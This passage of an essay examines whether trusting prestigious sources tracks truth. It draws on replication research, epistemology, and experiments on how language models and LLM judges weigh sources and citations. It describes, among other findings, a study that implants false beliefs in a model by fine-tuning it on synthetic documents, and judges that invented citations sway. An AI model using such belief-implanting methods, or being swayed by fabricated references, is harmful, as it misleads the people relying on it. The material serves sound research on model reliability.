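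*Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) found that one original study and one replication often contain too little information for a firm verdict. Pooling each pair and correcting for bias in the original gave evidence of some effect in 59.2 to 81.3 percent of cases. Well over half of SCORE claims may therefore have some truth in them, although the effects are probably much smaller than the original papers reported.

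Errors in replication also make any real link between prestige and truth look weaker. Suppose 60 percent of famous authors' claims are true, compared with 50 percent of other authors' claims, and that replications give the wrong verdict a fifth of the time for both groups. Then 56 percent of the famous authors' claims would replicate and 50 percent of the others', so a 10-point difference would look like a 6-point one. The weak correlations above are therefore compatible with a somewhat stronger link between prestige and truth. They also come almost entirely from the social and behavioural sciences, and the link may be different in physics or medicine.

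### The case for deference

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, considers a novice who hears two experts disagree and can't follow the technical argument. Goldman thinks the novice can still judge them by how well each answers the other, whether other experts agree, and each one's credentials, conflicts of interest and track record. A novice can check some track records directly. For example, anyone can see whether a predicted eclipse happens, even if they lack the expertise to predict it.

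Neil Levy (2021) argues more broadly in *Bad Beliefs* that people, including scientists outside their own specialty, depend on others for nearly everything they know about the world. Someone who distrusts the experts and investigates alone will usually lack the background to recognise a bad argument, and so is likely to end up further from the truth. Levy therefore considers deferring to reliable sources a rational response to evidence, and thinks people often acquire false beliefs because their surroundings contain misleading signs of expertise.

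These arguments support deference to expertise, and they support deference to prestige only where prestige indicates expertise. Goldman also sets a condition on counting heads. If Y would repeat whatever X asserts, Y's agreement adds nothing:

P(Y agrees | X asserts it, and it is true) / P(Y agrees | X asserts it, and it is false) = 1

Citing an experiment without checking it doesn't confirm its result, even if a hundred papers do so. The citations that Serra-Garcia and Gneezy read suggest that authors often don't check.

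The same problem arises when several status cues have a common cause. Suppose a claim has a 50 percent chance of being true, and a famous author, a top journal and a high citation count are each 1.5 times as likely to accompany a true claim as a false one. If the three cues are independent, together they raise the probability to 77 percent. But if the journal accepted the paper because of the author's name, and other researchers cited it because of the journal, they raise it to only 60 percent, the same as the author's name alone.

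### The case against

In *Epistemic Injustice*, Miranda Fricker (2007) uses the term "testimonial injustice" for cases where prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker too little credibility. In one of Fricker's examples, from the novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, a jury disbelieves Tom Robinson because he is Black, despite strong evidence that he is telling the truth. Testimonial injustice wrongs the speaker as someone who has knowledge to offer, and the listeners miss out on that knowledge.

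When reviewers dismiss a good paper because its author works at a little-known university, the loss to listeners is similar to the one Fricker describes, although she mainly has other kinds of social identity in mind. Fricker is mostly concerned with speakers who receive too little credibility, and thinks that receiving too much is not usually an injustice of this kind. José Medina has objected that credibility is comparative, so excess trust in some speakers can disadvantage others. This seems right for journals and conferences with limited space.

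Helen De Cruz (2018), in *Prestige Bias*, argues that prestige in academic philosophy works as a filter against women, people of colour and people from poorer backgrounds, and that it distorts philosophers' judgements of quality. Philosophy has no equivalent of a replication record to expose such a distortion.

A defender of deference can answer that a prestigious post can still be evidence of reliable work even if its holder got it unfairly, since good colleagues and time for research may improve the work of whoever holds it. Fricker also accepts that listeners need generalisations about which speakers are reliable, and objects to those that rest on prejudice. On this view, it can be reasonable to trust unknown authors somewhat less, because if experienced authors' results replicate more often than average, newcomers' results must replicate less often.

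But the penalty should be no larger than the difference in reliability, and Wu and colleagues found no relationship between a university's prestige and the reliability of its research. Deference is also harder to defend in philosophy than in laboratory science, because a philosophy paper usually contains its whole argument. A specialist reviewer can often assess that argument, and the author's standing then adds no further evidence about its quality.

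Reviewers have another reason to ignore authors' names, even when the names are informative. An ordinary reader wants the best available estimate of whether a claim is true, but a reviewer's verdict becomes evidence for other people, who can already see the author's name. If the name influenced the verdict, these readers will count it twice. The same applies to a language model acting as a reviewer, while a model answering a layperson's question is closer to the position of Goldman's novice.

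### Journals and anonymous posts

The replication studies compare published papers with one another, and all of these papers passed some selection before anyone measured their reliability. This selection shrinks the differences between them, so the weak results for citations and journal rank don't imply that a journal article is no more reliable than an anonymous social media post.

Source information may be much more useful for comparing journal articles with anonymous posts. A journal article normally has named authors with reputations to lose, describes its methods, has passed some review, and can be corrected or retracted. An anonymous post may have none of these safeguards. The replication projects did not sample such posts, so the size of the difference in reliability is unknown. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the new findings in journals are true, compared with one in ten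 of those in anonymous posts. A reader's estimate that a finding is true should then differ by 40 percentage points depending on the source, whereas the status cue in the earlier example changed the chance of replication by 8.

A model may therefore be right to trust a journal article over an anonymous post, even if its preference for Harvard over Bridgewater State is hard to justify. The article's advantage shrinks when the post includes a complete proof, or data and working code.

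The advantage of journals also depends on recognising real ones. Levy uses the term "epistemic pollution" for an environment full of false signs of expertise. Predatory journals, which charge authors a fee and publish with little or no review, are a common source of these signs. Their articles have abstracts, references and volume numbers, so a reader who judges by format alone would trust them as much as articles in real journals.

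## How training text can teach a model which sources to believe

Developers of language models choose training text from billions of web pages, too many to check by hand, so they have to judge sources largely by appearance. They leave most of the choice to software that scores the writing. The model can then learn which of the selected sources to believe from how much they agree with one another.

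### How a filter decides what counts as good text

When OpenAI prepared the text for GPT-3, its 2020 language model, it trained a classifier to tell curated text (Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had recommended) from ordinary web pages. A simple classifier of this kind counts the words on a page and gives each word a weight, which is positive if the word is commoner in curated text and negative if it is rarer. The page's score is then:

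score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ...))

Here x₁ is the count of the first word and w₁ is its weight. Pages with higher scores are more likely to stay in the corpus. The score does not measure the page's accuracy.

In 2022, researchers tested the GPT-3 filter on articles from high school newspapers across the United States. The filter was more likely to class an article as high quality if it came from a larger school in a wealthier, better educated and more urban area. Its scores did not match other plausible measures of quality, including factual accuracy and literary acclaim. The filter had no information about where a school was, so it must have been responding to the articles' language or topics.

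Many developers now use filters that select for educational value instead. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes the steps behind FineWeb, a large open collection of web text. FineWeb's makers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, then remove adult sites, pages that aren't in English, near-duplicates and pages that fail simple rules about repetition and format. This leaves 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). For a stricter version called FineWeb-Edu, they had Meta's Llama 3 model rate pages for educational value from 0 to 5, then trained a much smaller classifier to reproduce its ratings. Pages that score at least 3 make up 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9 percent of the total, so Llama 3's ratings influence which text many later models are trained on.

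Different filters favour different kinds of writing. *SmolLM2* (2025) compares FineWeb-Edu with DCLM, a collection whose filter lets through more conversational text. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu did better on tests of school and university subjects, while those trained on DCLM did better on two tests of common sense. The SmolLM2 team chose a mix of 60 percent FineWeb-Edu and 40 percent DCLM.

*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) tested whether educational filters respond to style when the content stays the same. A language model rewrote 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information, and three filters scored both versions. The average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49 with the FineWeb-Edu filter, and from just under 1.2 to about 1.6 with two filters from the chip maker Nvidia. Between 5 and 7 percent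 of the pages, depending on the filter, originally scored 2 or less but passed the usual threshold of 3 after rewriting, which is a large effect for a filter that keeps only about 9 percent of the text.

The problem seems to come partly from the ratings the filters learned from. When master's students rated 100 of the pages whose scores had changed most, using the same instructions as the language model, their ratings averaged 0.77 points lower. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also cite a 2025 critique by Saada and colleagues, which found limits to how well such filters separate high-quality from low-quality text. However, automatic rewriting sometimes changes more than style, so part of the rise in scores was deserved if the rewriting also removed clutter or made an explanation clearer.

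A filter that favours formal writing could favour prestigious institutions even without using their names. Suppose universities and hobbyists each write half of the web pages on a subject, their pages are equally accurate, and the filter keeps 15 percent of the universities' pages and 5 percent of the hobbyists'. Universities would then supply three-quarters of the remaining pages. Neither audit compared prestigious institutions with obscure ones, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

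### Which version of a conflicting fact a model keeps

A filtered corpus still contains many contradictions. *Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test of how models deal with them. Li and colleagues invented 1,000 people and gave each one two biographies that disagreed about date and place of birth, university, subject and employer. One version appeared in five texts in one style, such as a newspaper's, and the other in five texts in another style, such as a novel's. Li and colleagues then fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), on all the texts together.

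To see which version the model had kept, the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to short, plain statements of each. A result of 50 percent means the model had no preference between the styles.

| Styles in conflict | Share of facts on which the model favoured the first |
|---|---|
| Newspaper and novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report and novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper and social media | 60.7% |
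| Good spelling and poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Scientific report and social media | 59.1% |
| Newspaper and scientific report | 50.3% |
| Social media and novel | 50.2% |

The model favoured formal writing over informal, but had no preference between the two formal styles or between the two informal ones. Both versions appeared equally often, so repetition can't explain this. A match between the style of the training text and the style of the test can't explain it either, because the model favoured newspapers over novels by about the same margin when Li and colleagues wrote the test statements in the style of a novel. The size of the preference depended heavily on the type of fact. The model favoured newspapers over novels on 80 percent of birth dates but only 55 percent of employers.

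Three other models also favoured newspapers over social media, by 57 to 77 percent. Two of them were Chinese models that Li and colleagues tested in Chinese. Within one family of models, larger models had a stronger preference. The people were fictional, so the models had no earlier knowledge of them and must have acquired the preference for formal text before the experiment.

### How agreement earns a source its weight

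Li and colleagues suggest that models favour a style when texts in that style usually agree with the rest of the corpus. Newspapers and scientific reports mostly give the same dates and places as other documents, whereas novels often don't. A model that learns this can predict other documents better by giving more weight to newspapers.

Li and colleagues tested the idea with invented newspapers, so that the model could not have learned their reputations in earlier training. They divided the newspapers into two groups that gave conflicting versions of people's biographies, each beginning with "According to" and the newspaper's name. For some people, they added biographies without a source and varied the share that supported the first group's version, from half upwards. They then tested the model on other people, for whom it had seen only one biography from each group. When the added biographies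 had supported both groups equally, the model showed almost no preference. As the share supporting the first group rose, the model increasingly favoured that group's version for these other people too.

In another version, the clue was a number instead of a name. Every biography cited the same invented newspaper, and only the volume number (below 1,000 or above) showed which group the biography belonged to. The model again learned to favour the better supported group.

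The same method removed the preference for newspapers over novels when the added biographies supported both styles equally, and reversed it when they supported the novels by nine to one. Agreement with other text can therefore create or remove a preference, which makes it a plausible origin for the preferences models acquire in pretraining. Li and colleagues did not have the computing power to test that directly.

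A source can earn weight in this way without being right. Suppose that a newspaper and a blog contradict each other on 100 questions. Other pages repeat the newspaper's version 80 times and the blog's version 20 times, but the newspaper is right on only 40 questions. In pretraining, a model's error on each question is −log of the probability it gave to the version that the next page contains. Its average error depends as follows on how much it favours the newspaper:

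| Probability given to the newspaper's version | Average error |
|---|---|
| 50%, no preference | 0.69 |
| 80%, how often other pages agree with the newspaper | 0.50 |
| 40%, how often the newspaper is right | 0.84 |

Training pushes the model towards 80 percent, and would do the same if the newspaper were right on every question. A model that weighted the newspaper by its accuracy would predict the corpus worse than a model with no preference.

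Agreement is often a good guide to truth, because people who look into the same fact independently tend to reach the same answer. But pages also agree because their authors copy from one another. Later citations seldom mention a failed replication, so pages in a corpus can keep repeating a famous result long after it failed to replicate. Goldman's novice would discount experts who only repeat one another, but training a model to predict the next word doesn't similarly push it to discount a page that paraphrases another, since it has to predict both.

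In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether truth has any advantage of its own. He trained models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one corpus, while in the other they followed a single false rule for each type of problem. If training favoured truth as such, the correct answers should have done better in both.

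Earlier studies usually compared the probability of the correct answer with that of one wrong answer. Krestnikov shows that this comparison is misleading when errors vary. Suppose a model gives half its probability to the correct answer and divides the other half equally among ten possible errors. The correct answer then beats any single error by 50 percent to 5, although the model is only reproducing how often correct and incorrect answers appeared in training. Krestnikov instead added up the probabilities of all the errors that could have occurred:

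share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(each possible error))

On this measure, a model that only copies the frequencies in its training text scores 50 percent. A model with 86 million parameters scored 59 percent when the errors were random and 48.8 percent when they followed a consistent false rule. Krestnikov traces the small shortfall from 50 percent to differences in answer length. Models with between 418 million and 3 billion parameters scored about 55 to 57 percent with random errors and 49 to 51 percent with a consistent false rule. Correct answers therefore had a modest advantage over random errors but none over a consistent false rule.

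The one exception was a rule that altered only the first multiplication in a calculation. Correct answers kept a small advantage over it, which Krestnikov could not explain. Better controls failed to support Krestnikov's earlier claim that models prefer truth because it is easier to compress, and Krestnikov withdrew the claim.

When a consistent error was more common than the truth, the models preferred the error. They chose the false answer in 72 percent of pairs when 60 percent of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90 percent when 80 percent did. Krestnikov found that models did not resist consistent errors in real prose either. When half the paragraphs in a corpus of Wikipedia text had every "France" changed to "Japan", every "Paris" to "Tokyo" and so on, the models did not favour the original versions.

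These models are far smaller than commercial ones, about which Krestnikov makes no claims. If larger models learn the same way, they should partly filter out mistakes that differ from page to page, but not a mistake that hundreds of papers repeat in the same form. A false result from a famous study is more likely to be the repeated kind.

### Learning more from a source with a good record

A source's track record might also change how much a model learns from it later. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) gave the first clear demonstration of this, using a model with 2.8 billion parameters.

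The researchers replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra. The training text included definitions that linked aliases to people, as well as questions and answers about the aliases. Each definition began with one of two random six-character strings, which acted as the names of two sources. The answers agreed with the reliable source's definitions and contradicted the unreliable source's. For example, if the reliable source had defined "xyz" as Cleopatra, an answer might give the occupation of xyz as queen.

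In a second stage, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model on both sources' definitions of aliases it had not seen before. This stage included no questions and answers, so the model gained nothing by treating the sources differently. Afterwards, it still answered questions about the new aliases more accurately when the definition came from the reliable source, even though it had learned to predict the wording of both sources' definitions equally well.

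The difference was small but statistically clear across 20 repetitions. It was noticeable starting at 1 billion parameters and was larger in bigger models. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also found it in three other model families and, more weakly, in small models they trained from scratch.

They then made the sources less consistent, so that the reliable one was right 95 percent of the time and the unreliable one 5 percent. The model absorbed the reliable source's false definitions more than the unreliable source's true ones, even though the training text contained answers showing which definitions were false. This is close to credulity in the sense used here, because a source's good record led the model to accept claims that other evidence in the training text contradicted.

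Krasheninnikov and colleagues also began some of the new definitions with a third string that the model had never seen. When they asked directly who an alias stood for, the model did better with definitions from this unknown source than with those from the reliable one. They could not explain this, and the order reversed when they combined the two stages of training. The model may have learned to distrust the bad source more than it learned to trust the good one. For prestige, the equivalent would be a penalty for low-status sources without any bonus for high-status ones.

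Why ordinary training has this effect isn't settled. Each training example pushes the model's parameters in a particular direction. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that, after the first stage, definitions from the reliable source pushed the parameters in a direction closer to the one that would improve the related answers than definitions from the unreliable source did. Learning a reliable definition therefore helped with the answers too, but they could not establish what caused the two directions to align.

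They also examined the model's internal activity while it answered a question, but in the main version of the experiment they could not detect which source had defined the alias. The model had learned more from one source without keeping a detectable record of where the information came from. If pretraining works the same way, telling a trained model to ignore prestigious sources would do little about the facts it had already learned from them.

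Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, ran a similar experiment with two invented news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on the outlets' conflicting descriptions of what 60 fictional chatbots did. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included descriptions with no source, which matched one outlet or the other. They defined TechNews's reliability as the share of these descriptions that matched its version. They then asked the model about the other 20 chatbots, for which it had seen only the outlets' conflicting accounts.

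| Reliability of TechNews | Answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 100% | 98% |

When TechNews was right three-quarters of the time, the model gave its answer in 92 percent of cases. That rate may be reasonable, because a model that has to choose one answer is right most often if it always chooses the more reliable source, which here would make it right 75 percent of the time. But users would rarely see BusinessNews's answer, even though it would be correct on a quarter of the questions. The experiment recorded only the model's answers, so it can't show whether the model was also too confident in TechNews.

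The test was also simple, since the model only had to recall a description of the chatbot. When Berglund and colleagues tried to get the model to act as the more reliable source had described, the early results were inconclusive.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets both experiments as inference to an explanation, in which the model infers that a source is reliable because that would explain why its statements fit the rest of the training data. This interpretation describes the behaviour well, but the aligned updates that Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured could produce the same behaviour without the model forming anything like a judgement about the source.

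### Labelling text with its web address

In these experiments, each text carried a clear sign of its source. Pretraining text usually doesn't, as *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) points out, so a model has to infer the source from style and other clues. But models must learn more than style, because Schuster and colleagues found that they clearly preferred some named sources to others even when the information came in plain tables. Models presumably learn about named sources from documents that mention them, such as a news story that quotes a government agency.

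Developers could also state the source directly in a label at the start of each document. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) showed in *Physics of Language Models* that such labels can greatly increase what a model remembers. They trained models on invented biographies, with one-eighth of the text covering people who each appeared 100 times. The rest was "junk" about 100 million other people, few of whom the model saw more than once. The junk reduced the useful knowledge a model stored per parameter by as much as a factor of 20.

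Allen-Zhu and Li then put a special token at the start of every useful biography, and the loss shrank to a factor of 2. When each useful biography appeared 300 times, the loss disappeared. Nobody told the models what the token meant, so they must have learned from the text that it marked material worth remembering.

Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to a web domain such as wikipedia.org, but they did not test real domains. Their junk text consisted of facts that almost never came up again, rather than false claims. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn which labels mark useful text, but it does not show which of two conflicting claims the model would accept.

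Later researchers tried the idea on real web pages. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a method that places each page's web address before its text, then drops the addresses near the end of training so the model also works without them. This made pretraining up to 33 percent faster. Adding a suitable address to a prompt could also improve the finished model's performance and reduce harmful output, which suggests the model had learned to associate addresses with different kinds of text.

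The web address seems to carry information that a rough quality rating does not. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with addresses needed only 60 billion tokens to match one trained on 100 billion tokens without them. Labels giving the page's educational quality or its topic and format made no noticeable difference, but *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that quality and topic labels can speed up training if they are detailed enough. Combining two helpful kinds of label brought no additional gain.

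Labels can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages whose hidden structure the researchers knew exactly. Models trained with labels were worse than models trained without them at inferring this structure from a short prompt, but did as well or better when the prompt was longer. A likely reason is that a model that can read the answer from a label gets less practice at working it out from the text. A model that always saw a page's source in training might likewise become worse at judging unlabelled pages, although the study did not test this.

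These experiments measured learning speed and performance on general tests. None compared a claim from a respected site with a conflicting claim from an obscure one. A label such as harvard.edu would be an easy status cue, but training would encourage a model to use it only if it helped predict other text.

### Famous names in the training documents

The training experiment that came closest to testing prestige itself gave a mostly negative result. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studied how deeply a model comes to believe a false claim, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each claim, a language model wrote papers, news articles, textbooks and other documents that treated the claim as true. Slocum and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

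The method often worked well. A model trained on the cake claim would use it in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. Models usually kept their new beliefs when Slocum and colleagues told them they had learned something false, and when a second model argued against those beliefs. Beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, were much more fragile, so how plausible a claim was beforehand still mattered.

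Slocum and colleagues also varied whether the documents gave people and institutions well-known names, fictional names or no names. In this setting, the choice made almost no difference to how strongly the model came to believe the claim. Writing the documents in laypeople's language reduced belief somewhat, which fits the preference for formal text that Li and colleagues found.

This doesn't rule out an effect of prestige in ordinary pretraining. All 40,000 documents supported the same claim, so the model never had to choose between a famous source and an unknown one. In the experiments by Li, Krasheninnikov, Berglund and their colleagues, sources gained influence because their claims agreed with other text more often than rival sources' claims did. A closer test would include contradictory but equally plausible claims from well-known and little-known universities, and would vary how often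 the rest of the training text agreed with each university.

Models can learn from text which sources to rely on, but the experiments that established this used random strings, writing styles and invented outlets, so they don't show that commercial models have learned to favour prestigious universities or journals. To find out, researchers would have to test the finished models, for example by asking them to write CVs for imaginary scientists.

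## How human and model raters respond to citations and references

A language model can pick up further habits after pretraining, when it is trained on ratings of its answers. If raters prefer answers with citations, this training will reward the model for citing, whether or not the citations support its claims. Several large collections of ratings show how people and LLM judges respond to citations, but they contain much less evidence on whether raters care how prestigious the cited sources are.

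### How a small preference becomes a large habit

Reward models usually learn their scores from raters' choices using the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. The model predicts how often raters will choose one answer over another from the gap between the two answers' scores alone. If the scores are equal, it predicts that raters will choose each answer half the time, and if they differ by 1, that raters will choose the higher-scoring answer 73 percent of the time.

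Suppose A and B are the same answer, except that A has a citation, and raters choose A in 55 of 100 comparisons. Training starts with a gap of 0. Each vote for A pushes the gap up by 1 − P, and each vote for B pushes it down by P, where P is the reward model's current estimate of A's chance of winning. At first P is 0.5, so the 55 upward pushes outweigh the 45 downward ones. As the gap grows, the upward pushes weaken and the downward ones strengthen, until they balance:

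55 × (1 − P) = 45 × P

This happens at P = 0.55, which corresponds to a gap of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2.

So far the reward model has only reproduced the raters' mild preference. The preference can grow when the developer trains the assistant to earn high scores. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, and β is the weight of that penalty. The assistant that scores best under this rule multiplies the original odds of writing A instead of B by e^(gap/β). If the original model wrote the two versions equally often, the results are:

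| Weight of the penalty (β) | Share of answers with the citation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 0.2 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 98% |

Values around 0.1 are common, so a preference that raters barely show could determine most of the assistant's answers. Real training usually stops before it reaches this optimum, and the assistant would gain less from a citation that made the answer worse in other ways. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method, trains the assistant directly on the preference labels without a separate reward model, but it has the same optimum.

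Reward models learn superficial preferences. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) notes that they often give long answers high scores regardless of helpfulness, and can favour bold text.

### Citations that do not support the claim

For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a public website where people put questions to chatbots that could search the web, then chose between two anonymous answers. In seven weeks they collected 12,652 votes. To find out what influenced the votes, they added features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry formula:

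P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(difference in chatbot strength + γ × difference in the feature))

A positive γ means that users tended to choose answers with more of the feature. For the number of citations, γ was 0.209. An answer one unit higher on the study's normalised citation scale than an otherwise equal answer would have a 55 percent chance of winning, about the same as in the example above.

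Miroyan and colleagues then checked whether the citations supported the claims. For about 800 conversations, they had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash split the answers into claims and compare each claim with the web page it cited. Irrelevant citations helped an answer almost as much as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

A user would have had to open and read the cited page to notice many of the irrelevant citations. Some pages covered only a related topic, and some answers overstated what the page said.

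Miroyan and colleagues stress that their analysis shows only correlations. Answers with more citations may also be more accurate or complete, and users may have been responding to that. Gemini may also have wrongly labelled some supporting citations as irrelevant, which would make the two coefficients look more alike than they should, although human experts checked a sample of its labels.

### When researchers do the rating

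Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SciArena*, collected 20,832 votes in a similar comparison for questions about scientific literature and got a different result. In the first phase, 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications, took part after an hour of training. OpenAI's o4-mini judged whether the citations supported the answers.

| Feature of the answer | Search Arena | SciArena |
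|---|---|---|
| More citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| More supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| More irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 |
| Greater length | 0.334 | 0.141 |

The researchers rewarded citations that supported the answer and penalised those that did not, while the number of citations made little difference to their ratings. SciArena counted contradictory citations in the same category as irrelevant ones, so the comparison of irrelevant citations is not exact. Some of the penalty may have come from contradictions, which are easier for an expert to spot.

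Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 SciArena comparisons in which the researchers had chosen a clear winner. They separated the number of citations from their diversity, which they measured as:

diversity = −sum of p × log₂(p)

Here p is the share of an answer's citations that go to a given source. Three invented answers show how the two measures differ:

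| Answer | Number of citations | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Cites four papers once each | 4 | 2.0 |
| Cites the same four papers three times each | 12 | 2.0 |
| Cites twelve papers once each | 12 | 3.6 |

Hou and colleagues also controlled for answer length, the age of the cited papers and how much of each answer's content was missing from the other. Their statistical model allowed for differences between chatbots, subjects and question types. An increase of one standard deviation in diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while the same increase in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points.

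On these estimates, the researchers would tend to prefer both the first and third invented answers to the second. The simple citation count may have had so little effect in SciArena's own analysis because a higher count can mean either more sources, which the raters liked, or more repetition of the same sources, which they disliked.

The same pattern appeared in ResearchQA, a much smaller dataset with 169 usable comparisons by PhD-level annotators. Diversity was associated with an 11.7-point increase in an answer's chance of winning, and the number of citations with a 6.5-point decrease. The annotators also penalised mismatches between numbered citations and the reference list by 10.1 points. These results, like those from Search Arena, are correlational.

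### Why the public and the researchers differed

Expertise is one likely reason. SciArena's raters worked in research and could open the cited papers, so they were better able to recognise irrelevant ones. Search Arena was open to anyone, and people often ask a chatbot about a subject because they don't know much about it.

SciArena and Search Arena also produced their answers differently. SciArena gave both chatbots the same 30 passages from the scientific literature, so neither could do better by finding more sources. Zhao and colleagues removed bold text, bullet points and other formatting that might have influenced the votes. In Search Arena, the chatbots searched the web themselves, and one that found more sources may have written a better answer.

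Even expert raters can favour text with more citations. *OmniScientist* (2025) describes a voting platform on which PhD students and academic staff compared literature reviews written by AI systems. Reviews with more citations consistently did better, even when they discussed each source only briefly, and often beat reviews that analysed fewer, more important papers in greater depth. This account has no statistical controls, so it is weaker evidence than the analysis by Hou and colleagues. The task may also explain the difference, since readers expect a literature review to cover a lot of papers, and one with only five references has probably missed relevant work.

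### How LLM judges respond

Developers increasingly use LLM judges to produce preference labels because experts are slow and expensive, but the judges are a poor substitute on questions about scientific literature. Zhao and colleagues tested LLM judges on 2,000 SciArena comparisons, and the best, OpenAI's o3, agreed with the human choice 65.1 percent of the time. On a separate sample, a second expert agreed with the first 82 percent of the time.

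Hou and colleagues gave the SciArena comparisons to three open general-purpose models and Skywork, an open reward model trained to compare answers. The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changes when a feature increases by one standard deviation. Asterisks mark statistically significant results.

| Judge | Diversity of citations | Number of citations | Length | Unique content |
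|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | +1.8* | −3.5* | −1.2 | +4.2* |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +7.5* | −2.1* | +10.1* | +11.3* |
| Gemma 3 27B | +5.2* | +1.4 | +11.1* | +13.5* |
| Qwen3 30B | +6.2* | −0.4 | +9.4* | +18.0* |
| Skywork 70B | +7.0* | −12.8* | 0.0 | +9.2* |

All four models responded more strongly to diverse citations than the researchers did, although the models could not open any of the sources. The models responded differently to the number of citations. If a developer replaced the researchers with Gemma, the ratings would no longer reflect the researchers' dislike of repeated citations, whereas Skywork's ratings would exaggerate it.

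Hou and colleagues also got firmer evidence of cause and effect from an experiment on the ResearchQA answers, in which they altered one answer's reference list and nothing else. Using wrong publication years or scrambling the words in the titles lowered the judges' preference for the altered answer by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Attaching the web addresses to the wrong titles had a much smaller effect, significant for only two judges.

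The references therefore affected the judges' scores, but it's unclear what the judges were checking. A judge that checked whether the dates were possible should have penalised future publication years most, but all four penalised incorrect past years more. They may have recognised some of the papers from pretraining and detected the wrong year, though the experiment did not test this. Unlike the human annotators, the judges did not penalise mismatches between the numbered citations and the reference list.

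### Invented references

Adding an invented reference to an answer is a stricter test, because it makes the answer look better supported without improving it. Guiming Hardy Chen and colleagues found in *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024) that fabricated citations could make LLM judges less accurate.

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, tested the same idea on six LLM judges, all leading models at the time. They had a language model invent a plausible source, such as a book with an author, year and page number, and add it to one of two answers. They also had each judge repeat its original comparisons, because an LLM judge may change its verdict even when the answers stay the same.

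| Judge | Same verdict when asked again | Same verdict after an invented citation |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90.6% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 78.7% |
| Qwen2 72B | 90.4% | 77.9% |
| GLM-4 | 88.4% | 79.6% |
| Claude 3.5 | 91.5% | 86.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.6% | 84.6% |

The difference between the two columns estimates the citation's effect, which ranges from 24 points for ChatGPT to 1 point for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 kept its verdict slightly more often than GPT-4 Turbo after an invented citation, but its lead in the repeat test was wider, so its estimated effect is larger, at 5 points. These estimates are approximate because the repeat test used more comparisons than the citation test. They also count every changed verdict, including any that went against the answer with the invented citation.

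The format of the citation also mattered. Invented web addresses had less effect on every judge than invented books or quotations did. Ye and colleagues suggest that the models were used to web addresses, or that the addresses were too short to have much effect.

In one of their examples, a judge gave the citations as a reason for its choice. The judges in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, by contrast, almost never mentioned the expert labels that had influenced them. A judge may treat a reference as a legitimate merit of an answer, and so be more likely to mention it than a label identifying the answer's author.

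### Reasoning helps only when the judge can check

If judges rely on references because they can't assess the answer, models that reason at length before answering might rely on them less. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, tested this with two reasoning models and three ordinary ones. They attached statements from supposed authorities to incorrect answers and measured how often the judge still chose correctly.

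The judge took two kinds of test. In the first, it chose the better of two answers and was correct if it picked the one that the dataset marked as preferred. The false authority raised average accuracy by 8 and 2 points on two datasets and lowered it by 1 point on the other two. In the second, the judge answered factual questions with ten options, and the false authority lowered average accuracy by 11 to 17 points, depending on the subject.

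Wang and colleagues suggest that the false authority sometimes prompted a judge to check the answer more carefully, which would explain the gains. An invented endorsement may also have looked out of place. In the first test, the judge could compare the two answers in front of it, whereas the factual questions required knowledge it might lack. But the factual questions also had five times as many options, so their content may not fully explain the difference between the tests.

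The most informative comparison is between two DeepSeek models, the ordinary V3 and the reasoning model R1. The table gives their accuracy before and after Wang and colleagues added the false authority.

| Subject | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60% → 33% | 94% → 91% |
| Chemistry | 51% → 20% | 91% → 78% |
| History | 67% → 49% | 69% → 52% |
| Psychology | 78% → 66% | 82% → 70% |

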